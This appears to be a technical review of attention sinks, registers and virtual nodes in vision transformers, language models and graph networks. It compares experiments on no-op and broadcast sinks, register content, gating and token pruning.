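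### One network for graphs of every size

*Distinguished in Uniform* (Rosenbluth, Tönshoff and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, *uniform* approximation, in which a single network must approximate a function on graphs of all sizes. By this standard, virtual nodes and graph transformers can each approximate some functions that the other cannot.

A network with a virtual node can compute the square of the number of nodes. Every node starts with a 1, the virtual node adds these up and sends the total, $n$, to every node, and the readout adds up $n$ copies of $n$. A graph transformer can't do this for graphs of all sizes. Attention takes averages, so if every node starts with the same bounded features and there are no edges, the node vectors stay within fixed limits however many nodes there are. Even a readout that sums them grows only in proportion to $n$, which is too slow for $n^2$.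 The virtual node's advantage depends on taking a sum, so a virtual node that takes a plain average, as in Southern and colleagues' analysis, would lose it.

For the other direction, Rosenbluth and colleagues use graphs with two types of node and no edges, where the second type is $r$ times as common as the first. The softmax attention weights for the two types involve terms such as $1/(1 + re^9)$. A virtual node receives only sums or averages over the nodes, and they prove that a fixed network can't turn these into the required function for every $r$ and every graph size. The network's error grows without limit as the graphs grow.

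They also trained both kinds of network to compute the square of the node count, using graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, and tested them on graphs of up to 200. The network with a virtual node remained accurate, while GPS quickly got worse above 50 nodes. On the function that favours attention, both networks got worse on larger graphs, but the virtual-node network's error grew about twice as fast.

These results don't conflict with those of Cai and colleagues, because the networks they construct for softmax attention depend on the size of the graph. The one that visits nodes in turn needs 12 layers for 10 nodes and 102 for 100, so no single network covers every size. Their result for linear attention doesn't require the network to grow this way, and Rosenbluth and colleagues note that it also holds uniformly.

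On real data, the comparison depends heavily on tuning. Cai and colleagues added a virtual node to a simple graph network without changing any other settings, and its score on the peptide function task rose from 59.3 to 66.2, above all the graph transformers they compared. With better-tuned settings, Rosenbluth and colleagues found that the same type of network scored 68.6 without a virtual node and 67.3 with one, so much of the earlier gain had made up for poor tuning. Virtual nodes still helped on tasks that label regions of an image. The score rose from 38.8 to 44.8 on one such dataset, about the same as the graph transformer GPS at 44.4, and from 29.2 to 32.4 on another, well below GPS at 38.8.

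### How far does the comparison with registers go?

Like a virtual node, a register in a vision transformer doesn't represent a piece of the input, but it can gather information from all the other positions and send it back to them. Gilmer and colleagues' scratch space is close to what Darcet and colleagues suggest registers provide. The probes on registers could identify the type of aircraft in an image, which shows that a register can hold the kind of global summary a virtual node is meant to hold.

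A register doesn't shorten paths in a vision transformer the way a virtual node can in a graph network, because every patch can already attend to every other patch. Two patches are one step apart, and going through the register takes two steps, so shorter paths can't explain any improvement from adding a register. For a complete graph like this one, Southern and colleagues' formula gives a small increase in commute time when a virtual node is added.

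Attention doesn't use all its connections equally, however. Lee describes it as a soft topology, in which learned weights determine how much information each connection carries. Two patches whose queries and keys match poorly may exchange almost nothing directly, and a register that both attend to could carry more between them. The register would then strengthen their connection without shortening it. The commute times above assume that a random walk follows every edge equally often, so they don't rule this out.

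Registers and virtual nodes also differ in how other positions read them. An ordinary virtual node sends its vector to every node at every step, and the network has to learn to ignore it wherever it isn't useful. A patch reads a register through attention, where the register competes with all the other tokens for weight. A register with a short value vector can therefore absorb unused attention and help a head leave the patch almost unchanged. A virtual node that adds its message to each node can't do this, because giving it more weight doesn't reduce the neighbours' weight.

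Virtual nodes and attention sinks can have opposite effects on mixing. Designers add virtual nodes so that distant nodes affect each other more, but according to the over-mixing account of attention sinks, language models use the first token so that tokens affect each other less.

Registers resemble virtual nodes much more closely when a transformer's connections are restricted. In some layers of VGGT-Ω, only registers connect the images, so removing them would cut the images off from each other, just as removing a virtual node can leave distant parts of a graph out of each other's reach.

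## Is a sink empty, or does it carry information?

A register in a vision transformer could gather information from the whole image and pass it to every patch, as a virtual node does in a graph. It could also just absorb attention that a head doesn't need. An attention map looks the same in both cases because it leaves out the value vectors. The BERT studies measured the lengths of those vectors. Fesser and colleagues go further by working out what values and outputs each kind of sink should produce, then changing what trained networks read from their sinks and measuring the effect.

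### How to tell a no-op from a broadcast

A strong sink can act as a no-op only if its value vector is short. Suppose that sink $s$ gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention from a group of queries, and that the head's output for these queries is never longer than $\delta$. If no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon} .$$

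The limit holds because the other tokens share at most $\epsilon$ of the weight, so together they contribute a vector at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ long, and only that vector can cancel what the sink adds. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 5$, the sink's value vector can be at most about 0.2 long. The limit is of little use for weak sinks. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the same $\delta$ and $V_{\max}$ give a limit of 5.2, which excludes nothing because it is larger than $V_{\max}$.

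In a broadcast, the sink's value vector has an ordinary length, so every token that attends to the sink receives roughly a multiple of that vector. If we stack the head's outputs as the rows of a matrix $O$, then

$$O \approx a_s v_s^\top ,$$

where $a_s$ lists the weights that the tokens give to the sink. A matrix of this form has *rank one*, meaning that all its rows are parallel. The approximation is off by at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ in any row. Real outputs are never exactly parallel, so Fesser and colleagues use the *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 when all rows are parallel and 32 for 32 perpendicular rows of equal length.

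Under one classification, a sink is a no-op if its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, and a broadcast if its value vector has an ordinary length and the stable rank is close to 1. Neither measurement shows whether the vector depends on the input, so a sink that supplies the same vector for every image can still count as a broadcast.

A broadcast adds the same vector to every token, which preserves the differences between tokens, so it doesn't have to cause over-mixing. For example, adding (10, 10) to (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are as far apart as before. But the two vectors now point in nearly the same direction, and the next normalization step shrinks the difference between them when it scales them down.

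### Two artificial tasks

Fesser and colleagues first trained small models on tasks that call for one kind of sink or the other. Each input was a sequence of 32 random vectors. In the no-op task, a single head had to output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed direction and copy the rest. The head learned a sink whose value vector shrank towards zero. Sinks formed fastest when about half the tokens needed a zero output, but also formed when the head only had to reduce its output rather than remove it.

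For the interventions, they trained a variant with the same dedicated first token in every input. Tokens that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on this token, and the others put 1.2% on it. After multiplication by the output matrix, its value vector had a norm of 0.06, compared with 7.9 for ordinary tokens.

In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to find the token whose vector pointed furthest along a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of that vector to every token. Both layers learned to attend to the right token, with average attention weights of 93% and 97%.

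The table shows the mean squared error after each change to a trained model. In the broadcast model, each change applies to one layer.

| Change | No-op task | Broadcast task, layer 1 | Broadcast task, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 4.37 | 3.07 |
| Use the sink's value from another input | 0.019 | 0.10 | 1.95 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another input | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2.01 |
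| Remove attention to the sink | 0.14 | 0.59 | 2.27 |

Zeroing the no-op sink's value makes no difference because it was already nearly zero. Giving the sink an ordinary value raises the error about 27-fold, so attention to this token would pass on a large vector if the token had one. Swapping sinks between inputs could not have changed anything here because the first token is always the same.

In layer 2 of the broadcast model, the swap transferred the content of the other input. The error, measured against the correct answer for the swapped-in token, fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other input didn't have this effect. In layer 1, the swap hardly mattered, and the same error fell only to 1.87. Yet zeroing the sink in layer 1 did more damage than any other change. The network therefore depends on that sink, but mostly not for content specific to the input. The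 two layers have nearly the same attention pattern, so the pattern alone could not have shown this difference.

### Both kinds in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues then examined the sinks in large trained models. In both DINOv2-Large and the largest DINOv2 model, as well as a large OpenCLIP model, [CLS] is the main sink in the early layers, and patches are the main sinks in the deeper ones. The sinks are also specific to certain heads. In DINOv2-Large, some heads have a sink for nearly 80% of images, while heads next to them never have one.

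The sinks in the largest DINOv2 model fall into two groups. Most of those in early to middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as a no-op requires. Those in deeper layers have value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near 1, so they look like broadcasts. OpenAI's large CLIP model has the same two groups.

In the DINOv2 model with registers, the registers take most of the attention that would otherwise go to sinks at [CLS] or patches. Most of the register sinks still have short value vectors, and a smaller number still act as broadcasts. Adding registers therefore moves the sinks to new positions without changing what the heads do with them.

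An experiment tested whether these groups work differently by changing the sinks' values and measuring how much the patch vectors in the final layer changed. No-op sinks behaved as in the artificial task. Setting their values to zero had little effect, as did replacing them with the head's average sink value or a sink value from another image. Inserting an ordinary value or removing attention to the sink was much more disruptive. Without the sink, its attention weight goes to the other tokens, as it does when a language model loses its first token.

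Zeroing the values of broadcast sinks changed the patches substantially, so the network depends on what these sinks supply. But replacing a sink's value with the head's average, or with the value from a different image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value. In the heads that Fesser and colleagues tested, most of what the patches receive from a broadcast is therefore not specific to the image. A head that broadcasts from a patch of sky in a photograph of an aeroplane could add nearly the same vector in a photograph of a dog.

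This makes the broadcast resemble a learned constant, or bias, that later layers depend on. OpenCLIP likewise kept its accuracy when a constant key and value replaced its outliers, and Llama 2 7B kept its accuracy when averages replaced its massive activations.

### Evidence that registers do describe the image

Darcet and colleagues trained probes that could identify an aeroplane from a single high-norm patch or register, which would be impossible if the vector were the same for every image. This does not show whether the network itself uses the information.

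In *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, Lappe and Giese (2025) found that the last-layer output at [CLS] in the largest DINOv2 model resembles the part of it that comes from registers more than the part that comes from patches. They measured similarity by comparing how two sets of vectors arrange the same images. The measure first subtracts the average over all images, so a contribution that was the same for every image would not affect the result.

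This suggests, but doesn't prove, that [CLS] gets information about the image from the registers. [CLS] attends mostly to patches for some images and almost ignores them for others, so the amount it takes from the registers would differ between images even if the registers' values were constant.

Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image from each of 1,000 classes, and tested it on the output from patches alone. It did poorly in the two larger models. They conclude that the class information doesn't come from the patches. However, removing a large constant vector from every input could also lower the accuracy of a classifier trained with that vector present.

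The clearest evidence about what registers contain comes from Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*. They trained a decoder to rebuild images from the final token vectors of frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 models with four registers. From the four registers alone, the decoder recovered some of each image's colour and texture but lost most of the objects and their layout.

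The registers also helped when the decoder had all the patches. The next table compares the rebuilt images with the originals. FID measures how much the two sets of images differ overall, and PSNR measures how closely each rebuilt image matches its original, pixel by pixel.

| Model | Input to decoder | FID (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Patches | 0.521 | 19.49 |
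| DINOv2 | Patches and registers | 0.472 | 19.73 |
| DINOv3 | Patches | 0.467 | 20.30 |
| DINOv3 | Patches and registers | 0.442 | 20.54 |

The gains are small but consistent across three training runs. In a separate analysis of DINOv2, Drexlin and colleagues found that correcting the average colour accounted for 43% of the reduction in pixel error. The rest came from detail that varied across the image.

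A linear probe given the average of the patch vectors explained 73.5% of the variation in average colour between images, and adding the registers raised this to 82.0%. Coarse layout was much harder to predict, and registers helped only a little. When the probe received every patch vector instead of their average, shuffled registers and random noise gave no benefit on average, so the improvement must come from the information registers contain about the particular image.

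Drexlin and colleagues swapped registers between images and found that the rebuilt images changed in a predictable way. When they kept an image's patches but took the registers from a recoloured copy, the rebuilt image's average colour shifted towards that of the copy. In 20 swaps between different scenes, brightness changed in the expected direction 19 times, and a measure of sharpness did so all 20 times.

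DINOv2's patches also carry the information about colour and blur found in its registers. A small network could predict the registers from the patches well enough to improve generated images, lowering their FID from 1.82 to 1.64. The registers probably make this information easier to read rather than adding information that the patches lack.

Two other studies associate registers with the general appearance of a scene, but less directly. In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors of test-time registers vary more smoothly than those of other tokens. They measured smoothness across the coordinates of a vector, which correlates only moderately with smoothness across the image.

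In *YARD*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) try to stop vision-language models from describing objects that aren't in the image. They compare the model's normal predictions with those it makes from a degraded view of the image, and suppress the words that the degraded view favours. When they used registers as the degraded view, 19.7% of captions still mentioned absent objects, compared with 21.7% when they used no image input instead. That fits the idea that registers hold a vague description of the image, though the difference is small.

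### How both results can be true

Swapping a sink between images hardly affected DINOv2's own patches, but swapping registers clearly changed what a decoder drew. The easiest way to reconcile these results is to split the sink's value for an image $x$ into a constant part and a part that varies:

$$v_s(x) = c + u(x) .$$

Suppose $c$ has length 10 and $u(x)$ has length 1. Zeroing the sink changes its value by about 10. Replacing it with its average over many images changes it by 1, and swapping in the value from an unrelated image changes it by about 1.4. By these tests the sink looks almost constant, but $u(x)$ can still encode whether the image is bright or blurred, and a probe can read this easily. Drexlin and colleagues standardize each feature before fitting their probes, which subtracts the constant part and scales up the part that varies.

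The experiments also differ in what reads the registers. Fesser and colleagues measured the effect on the patches, which may mainly need a constant, while Lappe and Giese measured the effect on [CLS], which has to summarize the image. Drexlin and colleagues trained their decoder to use the registers, so their swaps show that the information is available but not that DINOv2 relies on it. Swapping register values between images and measuring the effect on [CLS] would test this reliance more directly.

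### Catch, tag, release

Even a constant vector can carry information if only some tokens receive it, because it then marks those tokens as a group. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes that language models use some sinks this way. In this account, a sink *catches* the attention of a group of later tokens and *tags* them by adding the same vector to each. The residual stream then carries the tagged tokens forward (the *release*), and a later layer can identify them by their tag.

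In one task that illustrates this, a model must average the numbers after a [SEP] token and ignore the ones before it. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$, and [SEP] starts as $(0, -s)$ for some large $s$. In the first layer, the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors, and the value matrix zeroes the first coordinate and negates the second.

For example, take the sequence 3, 1, [SEP], 2, 4 with $s = 30$. In the first layer, the tokens 2 and 4 have a score of 30 for [SEP] and at most 17 for any number, so they put nearly all their weight on [SEP]. Its value is (0, 30), which turns them into about (2, 29) and (4, 29). The tokens 3 and 1 come before [SEP] and can't attend to it, so they receive (0, 1) from each other or themselves and become (3, 0) and (1, 0). [SEP] attends to itself and becomes (0, 0).

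The second layer compares only the second coordinates. The last token has a score of about 29 × 29 for each tagged token and 0 for the rest, so it attends equally to 2 and 4 and outputs their average, 3.

This sink has to supply a large vector for the model to work, whereas the sink in the averaging task that Ran-Milo analysed had to supply almost nothing. Two similar tasks can therefore need opposite kinds of sink, depending on whether the head has to mark tokens or leave them unchanged. The tag in the first task is the same for every text, and the information lies in which tokens receive it.

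Zhang and colleagues prove that the mechanism can solve tasks like this, although they say they prove that such tasks make it necessary. Their theorem starts from suitable weights and shows that these weights give the right average as $s$ grows, which doesn't rule out a model solving the task another way. The later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks* (2025), claims only that the mechanism can solve such a problem and emerges when a model trains on it.

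Some evidence comes from a real model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 has two sinks, and later tokens attend to one or the other. The head's outputs form clusters that match the sink each token attended to, and similar clusters are visible in layer 17. This fits the account, but tokens that share a sink also tend to come from the same part of the text, which alone might explain the clusters.

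An experiment with compressed models gives some further support. Zhang and colleagues removed half the parameters of Phi-3 Medium with three methods. Only OATS explicitly preserves the low-rank part of each weight matrix. They link this part to sinks because removing it from one layer's attention matrices also removed that layer's sinks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three compressed models scored similarly when the prompt contained no worked examples. The advantage of OATS grew as they added examples, and a model would need to tell these examples apart. But the methods differ in more than their effect on sinks, so lost tags may not explain the advantage.

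A tag can also depend on the text. A full stop can attend to the statement before it, so its value vector may reflect the statement's content. Any later token that attends to the full stop receives that vector. *Attention Sinks* reports that probes can classify statements as true or false from the tags. In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the mechanism involves more heads and accounts for more of the variation between token vectors.

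As with registers, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that a later layer uses it. Swapping the tags of a true and a false statement would test whether one does. The account also covers only some sinks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first token acts as a no-op or a bias, and that sinks later in the text do the tagging.

### Visual sinks in multimodal models

A multimodal model such as LLaVA-1.5 turns an image into tokens and adds them to a language model's input. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) noticed that the text attends strongly to a few image tokens unrelated to the words. The same image tokens get this attention whether the word is "knife" or "cup", and most of them show background.

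The visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B look like ordinary language-model sinks. The model is based on Llama 2, and its visual sinks have massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533, as does the first token of a text. Kang and colleagues therefore identify a visual sink by how large these coordinates are after normalization.

Most of the evidence suggests that visual sinks are empty. When Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them, the model's scores hardly changed, but the scores dropped clearly when the same number of random image tokens were blocked. The sinks also added much less to the text's residual stream than other image tokens, after accounting for the length of the vectors.

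Some of these tokens may start as high-norm patches in the image encoder. When Jiang and colleagues moved such patches onto a test-time register, the language model's attention no longer concentrated on them. If the tokens do come from these patches, they probably hold a summary of the image, and the language model makes little use of it.

Kang and colleagues tried to put this attention to better use. In heads that already focus on the relevant parts of the image, they moved 60% of the attention on all sinks, including those in the text, to image tokens that are not sinks. This required no training and slightly improved LLaVA-1.5-7B on most tests. For example, its score rose from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, which asks questions about images, and from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people.

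Doing the same in every head left the model unable to produce answers, and its scores fell to zero. This is consistent with the finding that the text can do without visual sinks, because blocking only those sinks leaves the first token available for no-ops, whereas the redistribution takes attention from every sink at once. If a head has 90% of its weight on sinks and 1% on the rest of the image, moving 60% of the sinks' share raises the image's weight to 55%. A head that had been adding almost nothing then adds a large amount of image content to every word.

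## Do networks use these positions because they have capacity to spare or because they must?

As LLaVA-1.5 shows, a network can do without some of its sinks and still depend on having others.

One explanation for these positions is that networks have spare capacity. A large network has more heads and longer vectors than many inputs require, and many inputs contain redundant parts, such as patches of sky, so the network learns to use capacity that would otherwise be idle. If so, larger models and more redundant inputs should produce more of these positions, and removing them should barely affect performance. The other explanation is that the network has to do something, such as switch off a head, and its architecture allows no other way to do it. In that case, the positions should persist until the architecture provides an alternative.

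A position can be necessary in at least three senses. It is necessary for a function if the network can't compute a particular output without it. It is necessary in an architecture if networks of that design can't work well without one, although a modified design could. It is necessary for good performance if networks of any design do worse without one. Ran-Milo's single-head theorem concerns the first sense and holds only for softmax. Gated language models have few sinks and predict text at least as well as ordinary ones, so sinks aren't necessary for good performance in general.

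A trained network can also depend on a position that a network trained differently would not need. Many experiments measure only this kind of dependence.

### How many heads can a model do without?

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how many heads do nothing useful on a given input. They studied 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A head can add almost nothing even without a sink at the first token, for example by attending to several tokens with short value vectors, so they compared 12 ways of scoring heads. Some scores use the attention weights, and others use the lengths of the value vectors or of the head's output. For each input, they set the output of the lowest-scoring heads to zero (or the highest-scoring, when the score was attention to the first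 token) and measured accuracy on MMLU.

On average, more than 12% of the heads could be silenced while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. For most models, the best score for identifying inactive heads was the average length of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer. Measuring only attention to the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average.

The silenced heads differ from one input to the next, so they are not necessarily spare capacity. The Llama 2 head that is active on code is dormant on Wikipedia, but deleting it would make the model worse at code. Such a head may just need a way to switch off, which a sink provides according to the necessity account.

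The test also doesn't show that the model could do without its sinks, because it removes the head's whole output. Removing only the sink would shift the head's attention to the other tokens, which can do far more damage.

Sinks are also far more common than heads that can be silenced. Nearly every head in Llama 3 8B has a sink by Gu and colleagues' measure. But a head can meet that measure's threshold and still give most of its attention to other tokens, so most heads with a sink probably still contribute something.

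The evidence on model size is mixed. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that scaling had little effect on attention behaviour until models became large. Sinks in Llama 3.1 and high-norm patches in DINOv2 become more common with size, as the spare-capacity account predicts, but some much smaller models have them too.

### How much fits into one vector?

Input vectors also have capacity to spare. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov and colleagues trained input vectors until a language model could reproduce a given text from them. A single vector could hold as many as 1,568 tokens, while an ordinary input vector represents one. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B, for instance, could reproduce 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, or 448 per vector.

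Even 448 tokens need well under the raw storage available in the vector. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so listing 448 of them takes about 7,600 bits, while a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits. The vector probably needs to supply less than 7,600 bits, because the model can predict part of the text from what it has already produced.

These figures show how much a vector can hold after training has optimized it. A memory token in an ordinary network has to collect its content in a single pass, and the Memory Transformer's bottleneck variant translated badly even with 10 or 20 memory tokens per sentence. A vector's capacity therefore doesn't reliably predict how much a network will store in it.

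The high-norm patches in the largest DINOv2 model lose much of their local information. A shortage of storage seems an unlikely cause. If one vector can hold hundreds of tokens, a patch of sky should have room for both a summary of the image and its own local content, although image patches may differ from language-model inputs. The network may not need to keep local detail that neighbouring patches also contain. Normalization may also contribute, because a few huge coordinates shrink all the others. In principle, then, storing global information doesn't require a separate position, although that may be the easiest place for training to put it.

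### Do wider heads form more sinks?

The head dimension is the number of entries in each query and key. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with 32 heads per layer and varied only this dimension. The sink ratio rose from 4.1% at dimension 8 to 9.8% at 16, 27.9% at 32, 37.7% at 64 and 46.0% at 128.

Wider heads also make the whole attention block larger, so they ran another series with the number of heads times the head dimension fixed at 4,096.

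| Heads per layer | Head dimension | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% |
| 256 | 16 | 10.4 | 30.8% |
| 128 | 32 | 10.3 | 41.1% |
| 64 | 64 | 10.2 | 44.1% |
| 32 | 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 16 | 256 | 10.1 | 52.1% |

The width of each head matters even when the total width across heads stays the same. A head with a sink must keep the sink's key distinct from the content keys, and the content keys distinct from each other. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.35 in 8 dimensions but 0.09 in 128, so a wide head can separate keys more easily.

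Wider attention heads produce more sinks, as the spare-capacity account predicts. But the extra dimensions may allow sinks without being the reason they form. A narrow head may need to switch off just as often but have too few dimensions to do so. Models with narrow heads do predict text worse, though this could be because narrow heads are worse at matching queries with keys. Adding a gate that lets heads switch off to both kinds of model would help separate these two explanations. If narrow heads lack a way to switch off, the gate should help them more than it helps wide heads.

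Changing the number of heads is a better way to test whether models form sinks because they have heads to spare. Sun and colleagues cut the heads per layer from 32 to 8 while keeping the dimension fixed at 128. Perplexity rose from 10.1 to 10.4, so the lost heads had been useful, but the sink ratio, the share of heads with sinks, fell only from 46.0% to 37.1%.

Sinks also tend to accompany good training, but good performance does not seem to require them. At a quarter of the usual learning rate, perplexity was 11.8 and the sink ratio was 18.6%. A model with a separate gate for each coordinate reached a perplexity of 10.0 with a sink ratio of only 4.5%.

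Softmax attention doesn't make strong sinks inevitable. Barbero and colleagues' models had almost none when trained on short contexts, so whether a softmax network forms sinks depends on its training as well as its architecture.

### What happens when a vision model has alternatives?

The necessity account predicts that sinks should go away once a network has another way to do the same job. Fesser and colleagues tested this by giving a vision transformer a separate alternative for each of the two uses they had identified. For no-ops, they added a gate to each head's output. For broadcasts, they added a *global pathway*, which computes one summary vector $g$ per layer and returns it to every token:

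$$g = \sum_j \pi_j W_V x_j, \qquad x_i' = x_i + o_i + \gamma_i W_O\, g .$$

The weights $\pi_j$ sum to one, $o_i$ is the output of ordinary attention, and $\gamma_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on token $i$. The summary doesn't occupy a position in the sequence, so no token can attend to it and it can't become a sink.

The pathway was first added to the two-layer model that has to copy one token's content to all the others. The second layer still used attention, with one token receiving 91% of it. The model no longer needed a sink for this function, but it still had one after training.

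They therefore added a penalty on the part of the attention update that all tokens share. The penalty is the squared length of the average update divided by the average squared length of the updates. If attention adds (3, 1) to one token and (1, 3) to another, the average update is (2, 2) and the penalty is 8/10 = 0.8. With the penalty, the largest share of attention that any token received fell to 6%, and the error stayed about the same. Removing the attention update then made little difference, so the broadcast had moved to the pathway.

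The main experiment used a vision transformer with 24 layers of 16 heads, trained on unlabelled ImageNet images with LeJEPA, a method that rewards similar outputs for different views of the same image. A head counted as having a sink if at least 90% of the tokens put at least half their attention on the same token. The sink was a no-op if its value vector was at most a fifth as long as the average for the other tokens, and a broadcast if it was at least half as long. The last three columns give linear probe scores for classification and segmentation.

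| Model | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Gate, global pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The gate removed the no-op sinks, as the necessity account predicts, but broadcast sinks became about 40 times as common. Adding the pathway and penalty to the gated model cut broadcast sinks by 86%. Fesser and colleagues conclude that giving heads an explicit way to switch off changes how the network shares information elsewhere. Broadcast sinks may have become more common because a gate lets each token keep only some coordinates of a broadcast, which makes sending the same vector to every token more useful.

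In language models, by contrast, gates nearly eliminate the sink at the first token. That token can't gather information from the text, whereas [CLS] in a vision transformer can gather it from the whole image. More than half of the gated vision model's sinks were at [CLS], so this difference may explain the opposite results.

The model with the pathway and penalty but no gate had the fewest sinks and clearly the worst features, so having few sinks doesn't guarantee good features. But this doesn't show that good features require sinks, because the penalty applied to every attention layer except the first and may have suppressed useful updates that didn't involve a sink. The model with all three changes had somewhat more sinks than the ordinary model and scored slightly higher on all three probes.

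These small differences could be due to chance, since each model was trained only once and stopped halfway through its planned schedule. The two models with the penalty also began training with each block's output multiplied by 1, versus 0.0001 for the other two. This alone can't explain the poor features, because the model with all three changes also started at 1.

The no-op result is fragile because it depends on the threshold for counting sinks. When all tokens, not just 90%, had to put at least half their attention on the sink, the ordinary model had only 0.02 no-op sinks per image, so the gate had almost nothing to remove. Broadcasts still increased under the stricter rule, from 0.02 to 1.56, so that result is more robust.

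Sinks were rare in all these models. Across the 368 heads in the 23 layers counted, the ordinary model averaged 0.45 sinks of any kind per image, or about 0.1% of those heads. An ordinary softmax vision transformer can therefore work with very few strong sinks, although weaker ones would not appear in this count.

A separate set of models gives firmer evidence on registers, with three full training runs for each version. The ordinary model scored 43.8 for segmentation on VOC 2012. Four registers raised this to 49.9, a gate for each coordinate raised it to 48.0, and both raised it to 52.2. On ADE20K, the scores in the same order were 16.6, 18.7, 18.6 and 20.0. Registers added 4.2 points on VOC 2012 even to a gated model, which suggests that they do more than give heads a place for no-ops, because the gate should already have met that need. Every version averaged between 69.1% and 69.5% accuracy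 on ImageNet, so neither addition was necessary for good classification.

### What happens when pruning removes a sink?

Token pruning speeds up a vision transformer by dropping patches partway through the network. Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) used pruning to test how much trained models depend on their sinks in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*. At a chosen block, they kept a random 10% of the 441 patches, in contiguous regions, and checked whether the model still gave its original prediction. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of 50,000 images.

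Pruning normally keeps DINOv3's [CLS] token and four registers. SigLIP 2, a model trained on images and captions, has no such tokens. From about block 6, its longest vectors occur at a few background patches. The table gives the share of predictions that survived pruning at block 6.

| Model | Change | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | None | 49.4% |
| DINOv3 | [CLS] and registers removed | 3.9% |
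| SigLIP 2 | None | 8.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | Five longest patch vectors always kept | 36.6% |
| SigLIP 2 | Five random patches always kept | 11.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | Test-time register added | 30.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Blank token added | 8.7% |

Keeping five random patches or adding a blank token hardly helped, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the benefit. Moving the large activations to a test-time register recovered most of the benefit, which suggests that the model needs these activations on some token, but not on a particular patch.

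Pruning at block 3, before the sinks normally form, gives further evidence that the patch itself matters little. Always keeping the five patches with the longest vectors at that point raised the share of surviving predictions from 0.6% to 10.6%, even though most of these patches would not have become sinks in the full model. Another patch can take over as the sink after such pruning, but usually none does. A sink had formed by block 6 in only 17% of trials, and in 92% of those it was at one of the protected patches.

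Wyatt and colleagues attribute the failures to the loss of information about the whole image. The failures could also occur because the model loses a place for no-ops, and the sink's share of attention goes to the remaining patches. Replacing each protected vector with its average over many images would help distinguish these explanations. If predictions survived, the model would need the sink but not its information about the particular image.

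A designer can also make a register necessary for a new function. In *Putting Registers to Work* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026), a register trained for each task ranks the patches and determines how many to remove at each layer, and is never pruned. With half the patches left at the end, a model trained this way scored 47.0 on ADE20K, and its encoder processed images 1.3 times as fast. The model started from a masked autoencoder, a type of model in which Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches, so a register can be useful even where there are probably no outliers to remove.

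The pruning experiments show that trained models depend on their sinks, but they don't show that a model needs an added position to perform well. SigLIP 2 has no registers or [CLS] token and uses some of its own patches as sinks. Without pruning, a linear classifier still reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet with SigLIP 2, compared with 85.3% with a DINOv3 model of the same size. SigLIP 2 is the only one of the eight models Wyatt and colleagues tested that has no added tokens, so other such models may respond differently to pruning.
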